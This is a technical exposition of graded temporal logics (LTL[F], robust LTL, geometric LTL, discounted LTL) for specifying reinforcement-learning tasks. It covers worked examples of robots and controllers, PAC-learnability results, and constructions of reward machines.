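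Both constants affect this rate. If a parcel on its side is worth 0.3, landing upright is worth up to 11 steps of delay, and S moves above D. If a parcel on its side is still worth 1/2 but the discount factor rises to 0.99, landing upright is worth up to 68 steps. A designer who adjusts the discount factor to reduce the penalty for waiting will also change how much care the robot should take with the parcel.

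With any constant above 0, this formula can't give uprightness absolute priority, because an immediate dump scores higher than an upright delivery that is late enough. Setting the constant to 0 gives uprightness priority, but a dump then ties with no delivery again. To give uprightness priority and still score a dump above no delivery, the designer would need a different formula, such as one that reserves all values above 1/2 for upright deliveries.

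*Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, by Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, gives a method for computing the constants from sample traces and the values those traces should have. Someone still has to rate the traces, so the method suits designers who find that easier than picking the constants themselves.

The repair depends mainly on u, which the designer had to name and equip the robot to sense. Without u, every formula gives the same value to an upright delivery and a dump at the same step, whatever functions the formula contains. A parcel left upright in a puddle at step 2 still scores 0.81, because u only records whether the parcel is upright.

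### Three ways to judge a system

A controller meets many possible sequences of inputs, and each of them produces a trace with its own value. Almagor and Kupferman distinguish three ways to combine these values into one number for the controller:

- The worst-case value is the lowest value over all input sequences.
- The almost-sure value is the highest v such that the trace scores at least v with probability 1.
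- The expected value is the average over input sequences, weighted by their probability.

The main example is a controller that decides when to replace the battery of, say, an electric car. A run lasts k steps. Each step has a charging station with probability p, and the controller can replace the battery only at a station. Early replacement is wasteful, so replacing at step t scores t/k. The controller scores 0 if it passes at least one station and never replaces the battery, and 1 if no station appears.

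Suppose that it always uses the first station. The first station is at step t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) · p, which gives a score of t/k, and there is no station at all with probability (1 − p)^k. Adding up the contributions gives an expected value of

(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (pk).

For k = 10 and p = 0.5 this is about 0.20, which matches the sum in the paper's appendix. The paper's introduction has a different expression, (1 − p)^k (1 − 1/k) + 1/k, which gives 0.10. That expression would be correct if every replacement scored 1/k regardless of the step, so it appears to be a slip.

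The same calculation for two more patient controllers, again with k = 10 and p = 0.5, gives:

| Controller replaces the battery | Worst case | Expected value | Chance of scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the first station | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| at the first station from step 8 on | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| only at step 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Waiting until step 8 has the highest expected value. A designer who goes by the worst case must reject it, because only a controller that takes the first station is sure to score above 0. This conflict grows in longer runs. If the controller starts looking for a station after a fixed fraction of the run, its expected value approaches that fraction as k grows, and the fraction can be chosen close to 1. Meanwhile, the guaranteed value of the controller that takes the first station shrinks towards 0.

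In the battery example, the almost-sure value equals the worst case because a run is finite and every sequence of stations has some chance of occurring. The two values can differ when runs are infinite. Almagor and Kupferman add a second requirement to their grant formula: if requests eventually stop for good, the system must never have issued grants on two successive steps. Since requests could always stop later, the system has to avoid two-step grants to be safe against every input sequence, so it can score at most 2/3.

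Now suppose that a request arrives with probability 1/2 at every step, independently and forever. Requests then stop with probability 0, so the second requirement holds with probability 1. A system that always gives immediate two-step grants has an almost-sure value and an expected value of 1, although its worst-case value is 0. Its high score depends on this model of the inputs, and the system scores 0 if a real client sends a few requests and then shuts down.

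The exact size of the constants also matters when scores are averaged into expected values. Almagor and Kupferman describe a disk-writing protocol that has to decide in the first cycle whether to close a connection, before it knows if more data will arrive in the second. Closing at once scores 1 if no data arrives and 0 if some does. Waiting scores 1 if data arrives and 1/2 if it doesn't. If data arrives with probability p, the expected value is 1 − p for closing and (1 + p)/2 for waiting, so waiting is better when p is above 1/3.

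If needless waiting scored 0.9 instead of 1/2, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but waiting would be better whenever p is above about 0.09. The best controller therefore depends on the scores themselves as well as their order, so the designer has to choose constants that reflect how much risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for a better one.

Almagor and Kupferman prove that some finite-state controller attains the highest possible expected value, and they give an algorithm that finds one. For each of the finitely many possible values, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces with that value. It runs these automata in parallel and treats the inputs as random, which gives an MDP. Every run eventually stays within some group of states. The algorithm labels each group with the highest value that the controller can secure from within it with probability 1,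 then finds a policy that maximises the expected label of the group where the run settles.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete: an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, and it is among the hardest problems with such a bound. Ordinary LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so grading does not raise the worst-case complexity class. The class stays the same if the designer also requires a minimum value with probability 1. The algorithm requires the probabilities of the inputs in advance.

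*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) extends quality operators to strategic reasoning about several agents with separate goals. Its graded values can express approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its own strategy.

### Grading without chosen weights

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, object to making the designer supply numbers. Their logic, robust LTL, uses the same formulas as LTL but has five truth values, which it derives from the formula itself. For G up, "the pole is always up", the values from best to worst are:

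| Value | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1111 | the pole is up at every step |
| 0111 | it is down at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | it is up infinitely often and down infinitely often |
| 0001 | it is up at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0000 | it is never up |

The four digits are the ordinary truth values of G up, F G up, G F up and F up. The five values are ordered, but there is no defined distance between them, so 0111 doesn't mean "three quarters true".

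Tabuada and Neider designed robust LTL for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". In LTL, G p → G q is true whenever p fails even once, so a single failure by the environment frees the system from every obligation. In robust LTL, the implication has the value 1111 only if the right side's value is at least as high as the left side's. If p fails at finitely many steps, q may also fail at finitely many steps, but not at infinitely many. The automaton for a formula with n distinct subformulas has about 5^n states, compared with about 2^n for LTL. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) lists later work that extends the idea to probabilistic and multi-agent logics.

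Tabuada and Neider also object that LTL[F] uses the minimum for "and" without defending the choice. If two requirements each have value 2/3, their conjunction is 2/3 under the minimum, 4/9 under multiplication, and 1/3 under a rule named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, max(0, a + b − 1). The designer can include any of these functions in F, which weakens the objection. But "until" and "always" have the minimum built in, so "always" cannot score a long trace with one bad step above a trace full of equally bad steps. Robust LTL also uses the minimum for "and", though Tabuada and Neider argue for it.

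Robust LTL avoids arbitrary constants but makes far coarser distinctions. A pole that falls once and recovers gets 0111 whether it recovers after one step or a million. It also grades ways of violating "always" but not ways of satisfying "eventually". F d can only be 1111 or 0000, so all three parcel traces get 1111.

Tabuada and Neider remark that quality is dual to robustness. The same five values could grade how well a behaviour satisfies a formula if 0000 meant false, the other four meant increasingly good forms of true, and negation followed a different rule. F d would then have a higher value if d held infinitely often than if it held only a few times, and a still higher value if d held at all but finitely many steps. They leave open whether one logic could handle both robustness and quality.

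The dual version also assumes that more is better, so it ranks a delivery sensor that stays on above one that comes on once, which the parcel robot's designer may not want. It also ignores how long the sensor takes to come on. P, S and D all get 0111 if d stays true after delivery, and 0001 if d is true for only one step.

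## How does geometric LTL turn delay into a chance of failure?

Geometric LTL (GLTL) still judges a formula true or false, but within random time limits. Each temporal operator has a window that closes with a fixed expiry probability θ at every step. With θ = 0.1, a window lasts ten steps on average. The graded value of a formula on a trace is the probability that it is true under this random timing.

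Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017 to specify tasks for reinforcement learning. They compare specifying a task to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the learned policy as the output. A good program works on every input, but a designer often has to retune a reward function for each new environment.

The geometric LTL paper uses μ in some places for the chance that a window stays open and in others for the chance that it closes. Here θ is always the chance that it closes, so 1 − θ corresponds to the discount factor λ (for example, θ = 0.1 gives λ = 0.9).

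### Windows that close at random

To evaluate F_θ d, first check whether d holds at the current step. If it does, the formula is true. If it doesn't, the window closes with probability θ, which makes the formula false, and otherwise the evaluation moves on to the next step. If d first holds at step n, the window has to survive n draws, so the value is

(1 − θ)^n.

G_θ g is true if the window closes before g fails, because g only has to hold while the window is open. If g first fails at step m, the formula is true with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^m, the chance that the window closed during the m steps before that. The formula ¬b U_θ g has value (1 − θ)^n if the trace reaches g at step n and avoids b until then, and 0 if b comes first.

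With λ = 1 − θ, these values are the same as those of discounted LTL. The parcel traces P, S and D again score 0.81, 0.35 and 0.90 under "eventually delivered", so the dumped parcel still ranks first. Only the interpretation changes, with the slow delivery now counting as a failure with probability 0.65. A robot that always delivers at step 2 therefore ties with one that delivers at step 0 with probability 0.81 and otherwise never delivers.

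The geometric distribution is memoryless, so the chance that a window closes at the next step is θ however long it has been open. A machine that evaluates F_θ d therefore needs only one state for "still waiting". With a fixed deadline of 100 steps, the machine would have to count steps.

### The specification MDP

Littman and colleagues turn each formula into a small MDP of its own, the specification MDP. For a single "eventually" or "always" it has three states: waiting, accepted and rejected. At each step it reads whether d is true and moves as follows:

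| Current step | F_θ d | G_θ d |
|---|---|---|
| d is true | accepted | accepted with probability θ, otherwise waiting |
| d is false | rejected with probability θ, otherwise waiting | rejected |

Larger formulas use these as parts. Negation swaps the accepted and rejected states. For "and", two specification MDPs run side by side with independent random draws. The combination rejects as soon as either rejects, and accepts once both have accepted.

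The next step is to combine the specification MDP with the environment. Each state of the combined MDP pairs an environment state with a specification state, such as "in the corridor, still waiting". The run ends when the specification accepts or rejects, and accepting gives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards and no further discounting, so the expected reward equals the probability of success, and any standard method for solving MDPs can maximise it.

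Suppose the parcel robot is one square from the door and each attempt to drive forward succeeds with probability 0.95. The window first has to stay open, with probability 0.9, and then the robot either arrives or is back where it started. Its value V therefore satisfies

V = 0.9 · (0.95 + 0.05 · V),

which gives V ≈ 0.895. Without expiry the robot would succeed with probability 1, since it can keep trying.

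### A task that no penalty can express

The main argument for GLTL over ordinary rewards is a small example in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a2 leads through a safe state to the goal, but with probability p the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. Action a1 never satisfies the specification and a2 satisfies it with probability 1 − p, so a2 is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

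Now try to get this choice from a reward function that pays 1 for reaching the goal and charges a penalty r for every step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Both routes reach the goal at step 2, where the reward is worth 0.64. The returns are:

- a1: 0.64 − 0.8r
- a2: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The 4 in the second line comes from adding up the discounted penalties for being stuck forever, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …. Action a2 has the higher return only if (0.8 − 4p) · r > 0.64p, so the penalty has to grow quickly with the slip probability:

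| Slip probability p | Penalty needed for a2 to win |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.05 |
| 0.10 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no penalty works |

Littman and colleagues give the cases p = 0.1 and p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, a2 scores higher than a1 only if r is below −0.48, which would mean rewarding the agent for bumping into things. Raising the penalty doesn't help because a2 can leave the agent stuck forever and penalised at every step, so its expected total penalty is higher than a1's. The problem is worse for a more patient learner, because no penalty works once p reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a slip probability of 0.01 is already too high.

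The GLTL formula for the task is ¬b U_θ g. Action a1 passes through a bad state before reaching the goal, so its value is 0. Action a2 reaches the goal at step 2 if it doesn't slip, so its value is (1 − p)(1 − θ)². This is positive for every p below 1, so a2 is the best action. Littman and colleagues name a1 instead, but this must be an error, since it contradicts their own statement of the problem.

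The formula solves the problem because evaluating it requires remembering whether the agent has touched a bad state, not because of the random expiry. Boolean LTL has no random expiry and also prefers a2, with satisfaction probability 1 − p against 0, and so does discounted LTL. Littman and colleagues explain that, with this memory, a reward function can apply a penalty on the first encounter only. In this example that penalty has to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), whereas ending the run without a reward, as the specification MDP does, works for every p.

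Expiry also brings back some dependence on the environment. Suppose a third route is completely safe but takes six steps. With θ = 0.1 it scores 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, while a2 with a slip probability of 0.3 scores 0.7 · 0.81 ≈ 0.57. The optimal agent then accepts a 30% chance of being stuck forever to save four steps. With θ = 0.01 the safe route scores higher, at 0.94 against 0.69. To choose θ, the designer still needs a rough idea of how long good behaviour takes in the environment.

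### A task with an order

Littman and colleagues also give a grid-world illustration with the formula

(¬blue U_θ red) ∧ F_θ (red ∧ F_θ green).

The agent must reach a red cell without entering a blue one, then reach a green cell. It can move in four directions, and each move has a 0.02 probability of going in one of the other three. In one grid, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. Under the optimal policy, the agent goes around the wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because blue cells are forbidden only until it reaches red.

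A reward function on cells alone has trouble with this task because it would have to make both red and green attractive, and the agent might then reasonably stop at either. The specification MDP adds the missing memory, and the product has 98 states, a modest increase from the grid's 25. The example shows that the construction gives sensible behaviour when a planner solves the product exactly, but it doesn't test how well an agent learns the task by trial and error.

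Brown University's *Understanding Language about Sequences of Actions* describes a later system that translates English commands for robots into the logic. The researchers tested it in two simulated domains and on a physical robot. Translating commands whose logical form the system had not seen remained an open problem.

### Independent windows multiply

GLTL and discounted LTL give the same number for a single temporal operator, but they differ once a formula has two. Discounted LTL takes a minimum or maximum, while GLTL multiplies probabilities because each operator's window closes independently.

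Suppose the robot delivers the parcel at step 2 and reaches its charger, c, at step 10:

| Requirement | Discounted LTL | GLTL |
|---|---|---|
| F d ∧ F c | min(0.81, 0.35) = 0.35 | 0.81 · 0.35 ≈ 0.28 |
| F d ∨ F c | max(0.81, 0.35) = 0.81 | 1 − 0.19 · 0.65 ≈ 0.88 |

If the robot had delivered at step 8 instead, the GLTL value would fall to 0.15, but the minimum would still be 0.35 because charging happens later. The product therefore rewards the agent for meeting each requirement sooner, while the minimum only rewards it for speeding up the one with the lowest score.

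Oddly, repeating a requirement can lower the score in the 2017 construction, because each copy gets its own window and the construction multiplies the copies' scores. On trace P, F d scores 0.81, but F d ∧ F d scores 0.81² ≈ 0.66. Repetition has no effect when conjunction takes the minimum instead of the product.

GLTL and discounted LTL differ most clearly on G p ∧ F ¬p, the conflicting formula of Alur and colleagues. If the agent leaves the p-state at step k, GLTL gives the product (1 − λ^k) · λ^k, which is at most 1/4, while discounted LTL takes the minimum of the two factors, which can reach 1/2. With λ = 0.9, leaving at step 7 is best in both logics, but it scores 0.25 in GLTL and 0.48 in discounted LTL.

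A formula that is false on every trace gets a positive value in GLTL because the windows for "always" and "eventually" can close at different times. The formula is true if the "always" window closes before the agent leaves and the "eventually" window is still open when the agent leaves. If the two operators shared a window, this could never happen and the value would be 0.

Making θ smaller doesn't remove the effect. The agent waits longer before it leaves, and the best value stays close to 1/4, although the Boolean formula can't be satisfied at all. For this formula, at least, the best GLTL value therefore doesn't approach the LTL value as θ shrinks. In 2021 Yang and colleagues listed GLTL among the objectives that do not, or are not known to, approach LTL in a limit.

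The limit of 1/4 assumes that the agent sees only the environment. In Littman and colleagues' product, the policy can also depend on the state of the specification, which includes whether a window has closed. If the agent learns that a window has closed before it makes its next move, it can stay until the window for "always" closes and then leave at once. The probability that this window closes first, and the agent succeeds, is (1 − θ)/(2 − θ), or about 0.47 with θ = 0.1. To follow such a policy after training, the robot would have to keep making the random draws and act on the results.

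### What happens when operators are nested

Alur and colleagues object that GLTL's semantics are unclear for nested operators. In G F b, for example, "eventually b" has to hold at many steps, and checking it at any one of them may take several more steps. It isn't obvious whether the outer window should keep running during that check.

In the 2017 construction, nested operators can produce strange scores. The formula F G up means "the pendulum eventually stays upright". On a trace where the pendulum is upright from the first step onwards, the inner "always" succeeds only when its window closes, and the outer "eventually" fails if its own window closes before that. The trace therefore scores 1/(2 − θ), or about 0.53, and the score approaches one half as θ shrinks, even though the trace satisfies the formula perfectly. Conversely, a trace where b never holds scores about 0.47 on G F b, because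 the outer "always" can expire successfully while the inner "eventually" window is still open.

An example in Gleyzer's *Weakly-Supervised Classifier Learning via Temporal Logic* (2019) is consistent with this reading. It shows the automaton that a conversion program produced for F (a ∧ F b) with θ = 0.01. When a occurs, the automaton has a 0.98 probability of moving to the state that waits for b. This is about 0.99², as expected if both windows have to survive the same step.

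Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a formal definition that settles the question. They translate a GLTL formula into an ordinary LTL formula with an additional proposition e for each temporal operator, which is true at the steps where that operator's window closes:

- F_θ φ becomes ¬e U φ, "φ happens, and the window does not close before then".
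- G_θ φ becomes φ U (φ ∧ e), "φ holds up to and including a step at which the window closes".
- φ U_θ ψ becomes (φ ∧ ¬e) U ψ.

Each e is true with probability θ at every step, independently of everything else. The value of a trace is the probability that the translated formula is true once these random events are added to the trace. (Their explanation in words gives a different translation of "eventually", which would reward φ for not happening. The numbers below follow the formal definition.)

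Nested operators now follow the rules of ordinary LTL. The translation of G F b is

(¬e₁ U b) U ((¬e₁ U b) ∧ e₂),

where e₁ closes the inner window and e₂ the outer one. If b never holds, ¬e₁ U b is false at step 0, so the whole formula is false whatever the random events are. An outer window can no longer close successfully on a requirement that is going to fail.

With θ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the definitions compare as follows:

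| Formula and trace | GLTL, 2017 construction | GLTL, 2023 definition | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G up, always upright | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| G F b, b never holds | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| F (a ∧ F b), a only at step 2, b only at step 5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The 2023 definition agrees with discounted LTL on all three, but the two differ when a trace has several chances to succeed. For F G p on the earlier trace with three blocks of p, discounted LTL counts only the best block and gives 0.38. GLTL gives the probability that at least one block succeeds, which is about 0.54.

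The choice of definition can also change which behaviour ranks highest. For example, two traces scored against the grid-world formula both avoid blue and visit red only once. The first reaches red at step 4 and green six steps later. The second reaches red at step 6 and green three steps later, so it finishes one step sooner. The 2017 construction scores them 0.12 and 0.15, ranking the second higher. The 2023 definition scores them 0.23 and 0.21, ranking the first higher because two windows run before red is reached and only one runs afterwards.

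It is not fully clear whether identical sub-formulas share an expiry event, but Yang and colleagues attach each event to a sub-formula, which suggests that they do. In that case, two ways of writing "always", G_θ p and ¬F_θ ¬p, would not be interchangeable inside a larger formula, even though they have the same value on their own. For example, replacing G_θ p with ¬F_θ ¬p in G_θ p ∧ F_θ ¬p would lower the value from as much as 1/4 to 0, because the formula would then join F_θ ¬p with its own negation.

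The objection about nesting therefore applies to the original construction, and the 2023 definition largely answers it. Yang and colleagues also use the definition to prove that GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable. However, a clear definition doesn't guarantee that the behaviour the designer intended scores highest. Gleyzer used F G green, with θ = 0.01, to teach a classifier which squares of a grid were green. The training path crossed four squares and then circled in one corner, and only the corner was meant to be green. The classifier labelled every square on the path green. Under either definition, that labelling has a higher value than the intended one, because it makes "always green" hold from the first step.

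## Can a policy be learned for a graded formula?

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner can find a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. For any margin ε and confidence level the designer picks, such as 99%, there must be a number N such that, after N steps in the environment, the learner returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best with at least that confidence. N may depend on ε, the confidence level, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

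Discounted sums of rewards meet this standard, but most LTL formulas don't. Grading a formula can restore the guarantee, but it then applies to the graded value instead of the Boolean formula.

### Why a tiny leak defeats plain LTL

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a robot that starts in a safe state and has two actions. The first always keeps it there, while the second has a small probability δ at each step of sending it to an unsafe state for good. The specification is G safe. Always taking the first action satisfies it with probability 1, but always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0, however small δ is, because the robot is certain to reach the unsafe state eventually.

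The learner doesn't know which action leaks. Suppose it gets a million steps and δ is one in a billion. It then has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing a leak. If it sees none, the two actions look identical, so the policy it returns can't depend on which one leaks. To stay safe forever, the policy must eventually stop using the first action if that one leaks, and the second if that one does. The same policy can't do both, so its satisfaction probability is at most 1/2 in at least one of the two environments. More steps don't help, since for any number of steps N there is a δ small enough to cause the same problem.

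Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true, which excludes nearly all of LTL. The formula a ∧ X a qualifies because two steps decide it, but F goal ("eventually goal") and G safe ("always safe") do not. In their example for F goal, one action leads to the goal with probability p and another leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is, and until it has seen one of these moves, it can only guess which action to take.

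The learner would succeed if it knew a lower bound on the probabilities of the possible transitions. If each has a probability of at least 0.001, then 4,603 tries without a leak are enough to rule out a leak with 99% confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) turn this into an algorithm for formulas of the form F goal. The algorithm works in stages, guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. It reduces the margin ε and the allowed chance of error at the same rate.

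If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. Later, ε also falls below the gap between the best simple policies and the next best, after which a near-optimal policy must be exactly optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the learner can't tell when it has reached it. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the result extends to all of LTL, because other formulas reduce to reaching a set of states.

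### How grading removes the jump

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL partly to solve this problem. Under G_θ safe with θ = 0.1, the window closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot succeeds. Otherwise the run continues, and the leaky action keeps the robot safe with probability 1 − δ. The value V of always taking that action therefore satisfies

V = 0.1 + 0.9 · (1 − δ) · V, which gives V = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9δ).

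The value is 1 without a leak, 0.991 for a leak of 0.001 and 0.917 for a leak of 0.01. Discounted LTL gives G_λ safe the same values when λ = 0.9. The formula in the 2017 paper lacks the factor 0.9 in front of the leak, which makes little difference for small leaks.

A small leak now has a small effect, so the learner only has to detect leaks that are large enough to matter. With ε = 0.01, a leak below about 0.0011 lowers the score by less than ε, so either action is acceptable. A larger leak shows up at least once in 4,100 tries with 99% probability. The learner can therefore try each action 4,100 times and choose one that never leaked, whatever δ is.

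Littman and colleagues relate this to the simulation lemma, a standard result about learning from rewards, which states that a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is near-optimal in the environment itself. No such lemma holds for LTL. If the leak probability is one in a billion and the model sets it to 0, the model is extremely accurate, but a planner that uses it may choose a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.

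### A horizon for every margin

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable if every temporal operator discounts. Let λ be the largest discount factor in the formula. If two traces agree up to step T, their values differ by at most λ^T, so nothing after step T can change the value by more than ε as long as

T ≥ log ε / log λ.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, T is 459 steps.

The learner can then treat the task as ending at step T. It records which propositions held at each step, and its reward at the end is the formula's value on that record, with everything later counted as 0. Algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist for tasks of fixed length. A policy within ε of the best for the shortened task is within 2ε of the best for the original.

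This proves that learning is possible, but the method is impractical. Even with a single proposition, there are 2^459 possible records of 459 steps, or about 10^138. Some definitions of PAC-learnability require N to grow at most polynomially, but the 2023 definition by Yang and colleagues does not, so "PAC-learnable" here doesn't imply that learning is fast.

The proof also fails if the formula contains undiscounted operators. In the leak example, F_λ G safe gives the leak-free action a value of 1 and the leaky action a value of 0, as plain LTL does. A designer who wants the PAC guarantee therefore has to discount the inner "always" in F G p, even though leaving it undiscounted was what stopped the formula from ranking a violating trace above a satisfying one.

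Yang and colleagues turn the horizon argument into a general test. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The Boolean formula F d fails the test because, for any H, two traces can agree for H steps without a delivery before only one of them has one.

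A second version of the test also bounds the learner's computation. It requires a program that reads the trace step by step and computes the objective's value to any requested accuracy. The program must produce each approximation after reading finitely many steps, and an algorithm can find the horizon by checking how far the program reads. The designer of a new logic can therefore show that it is learnable by analysing its values, without considering any particular environment or learning algorithm.

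For GLTL, Yang and colleagues derive a horizon from the random windows. If all the windows in a formula close at the same step, later events can't affect the result. With expiry probabilities θ₁, …, θ_k, this happens at any given step with probability θ₁ · … · θ_k, so a sufficient horizon is

H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁ · … · θ_k).

With ε = 0.01 and every θ equal to 0.1, H in GLTL is 44 steps for a formula with one temporal operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.9, 44 steps are enough for any number of operators. The GLTL figures are upper bounds, since the result is often settled long before all the windows close at the same step.

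Passing the test is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives 0 to the single trace abaabaaab…, whose runs of a keep growing, and 1 to every other trace. No finite horizon works for this objective, but learning it is trivial. A policy with finite memory in a finite MDP has probability 0 of producing that exact trace, so every such policy is optimal.

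Many existing methods for learning LTL objectives pass the test because they optimise a proxy for the LTL formula. They translate the formula into an automaton, add discounted rewards, and recover the best LTL policy only in the limit as the discount factors approach 1. How close to 1 the factors need to be depends on the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2019 algorithm of this kind, in which choosing a discount factor that guarantees an optimal policy requires assumptions about the unknown MDP.

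### When the best policy has to count without limit

Plain LTL always has an optimal policy with finite memory. Alur and colleagues show that discounted LTL may not, if its operators have different discount factors. Their example is an MDP with three states, which we can picture as a robot that queues for a charger, charges for as long as it likes, and then leaves for good to serve a customer. The length of the queue is random and has no upper limit. The specification is

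F_0.8 G_0.9 charging ∧ F_0.9 customer,

which rewards the robot for charging soon and for a long time, and also for reaching the customer soon. If it queues for k steps and charges for m steps, the value is the smaller of

0.8^k · (1 − 0.9^m) and 0.9^(k+m).

More charging raises the first number and lowers the second, so the robot should leave when the two are about equal. The right moment depends on the queue:

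| Steps in the queue | Best number of steps to charge | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 23 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 55 | 0.000014 |

A long queue reduces the first number more than the second because 0.8^k shrinks faster than 0.9^k. The robot can then charge for longer before the second number becomes the lower one. The best charging time grows without limit as the queue gets longer, so the robot has to remember exactly how long it queued. A policy with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many cases, so it charges for the wrong time after some queue lengths. Every queue length has a positive probability, so the policy scores less than the best possible.

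The designer can make the loss as small as they like. After a queue of 50 steps, only 0.000014 of the score can still be lost, so a policy that counts to 50 and then stops counting is nearly optimal. Alur and colleagues state that for every discounted formula and every ε, there is a finite-memory policy within ε of the best.

The problem disappears if all the operators have the same discount factor. If we replace 0.8 with 0.9, then 0.9^k multiplies both numbers and no longer affects which is smaller. The robot should charge for 7 steps however long it queued.

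### From a formula to a reward machine

Alur and colleagues call a formula uniformly discounted if all its temporal operators share one discount factor λ. They prove that every such formula has a reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every trace. They build the machine from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For a proposition p, the machine checks whether p is true at step 0. If it is, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step forever, and otherwise it pays nothing. The payments add up to 1 because (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1.
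- For ¬φ, every payment c of the machine for φ becomes (1 − λ) − c. The new total is 1 minus the old one.
- For X_λ φ, the machine waits one step without paying and then starts the machine for φ, which multiplies its total by λ.

"Or" is harder because its value is the larger of two totals, and the machine has to start paying before it knows which will be larger. It runs the machines for both sides at once and keeps track of

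D = (total paid by the first − total paid by the second) / λ^n,

where n is the number of steps so far and each total includes discounting. At each step, the combined machine pays whatever keeps its own total equal to the larger of the two. No payment exceeds 1 − λ, so from step n onwards either machine can add at most λ^n to its total. Once D reaches 1 or −1, the one that is behind can no longer overtake, and the combined machine drops it.

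An example is p ∨ X_λ q with λ = 0.9, on a trace where p is false at step 0 and q is true at step 1. The machine for p gives no reward, and the machine for X_λ q gives a reward of 0.1 at every step from step 1. After the seventh reward, D is about −1.09, so the combined machine drops the machine for p and follows the machine for X_λ q.

The combined machine must have finitely many states, so D must take only finitely many values, although it could in principle be any real number. It does so because each part eventually gives a constant reward, either 0 or 1 − λ. From then on, if both parts give the same reward, D either stays at 0 or grows by a factor of 1/λ per step until it passes 1 or −1. If their rewards differ, D moves steadily towards one of these limits. Arbitrary rewards don't settle like this, which is why the automata for their discounted sums could need infinitely many states.

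The formula F_λ φ ("eventually φ") has the same value as the chain of "or"s φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ ∨ …. Its machine starts a new copy of the machine for φ at each step and drops any copy whose value can no longer catch up with the highest. It stops adding copies when a new one could no longer have the highest value. "Until" requires a set of copies for each step at which its right-hand side might come true, so its machine can become very large.

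On the prompt delivery P, the machine for F_0.9 d gives no reward at steps 0 and 1 and a reward of 0.1 at every step from step 2 on, for a discounted total of 0.81. A machine that gives a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing afterwards would have the same total. So a standard learner that discounts a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is already optimising F_λ goal, even if its designer intended the Boolean formula F goal.

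Once the designer has a reward machine, ordinary methods can find a policy. If the MDP is known, a planner combines it with the machine and computes an exactly optimal policy, which uses the machine's state as its memory. If the MDP is unknown, the designer can use any algorithm that learns from discounted rewards. The charging formula with mixed factors can't have a finite reward machine like this, because the machine would give it an optimal policy with finite memory, and no such policy exists.

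### What is still open

Alur and colleagues summarise the position as follows:

| Specification | Memory that an optimal policy may need | Exact synthesis, known MDP | PAC learning, unknown MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | finite | possible | possible |
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible in general |
| Discounted LTL, mixed factors | infinite | open | possible |
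| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | finite | possible | possible |

The open problem is to find an algorithm that computes an exactly optimal policy, if one exists, for any discounted formula and any known MDP. No solution appears to have been published as of December 2026. A planner can already get within any chosen margin of the optimal value by cutting the task off at the horizon T, so the problem matters more for theory than for practice.

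Results on discounted sums suggest that learning a policy for a graded formula may be hard. Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, proved that no algorithm can compare such automata in general. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, study the probability that a policy makes a discounted sum of rewards equal a target exactly. They can compute the highest probability achievable with finite memory, but computing it over all policies remains an open problem.

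In one of their examples, a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0. This can't happen in discounted LTL, where some finite-memory policy always gets close to the best value. With an exact target, though, a sum that misses by a tiny amount counts as a failure.

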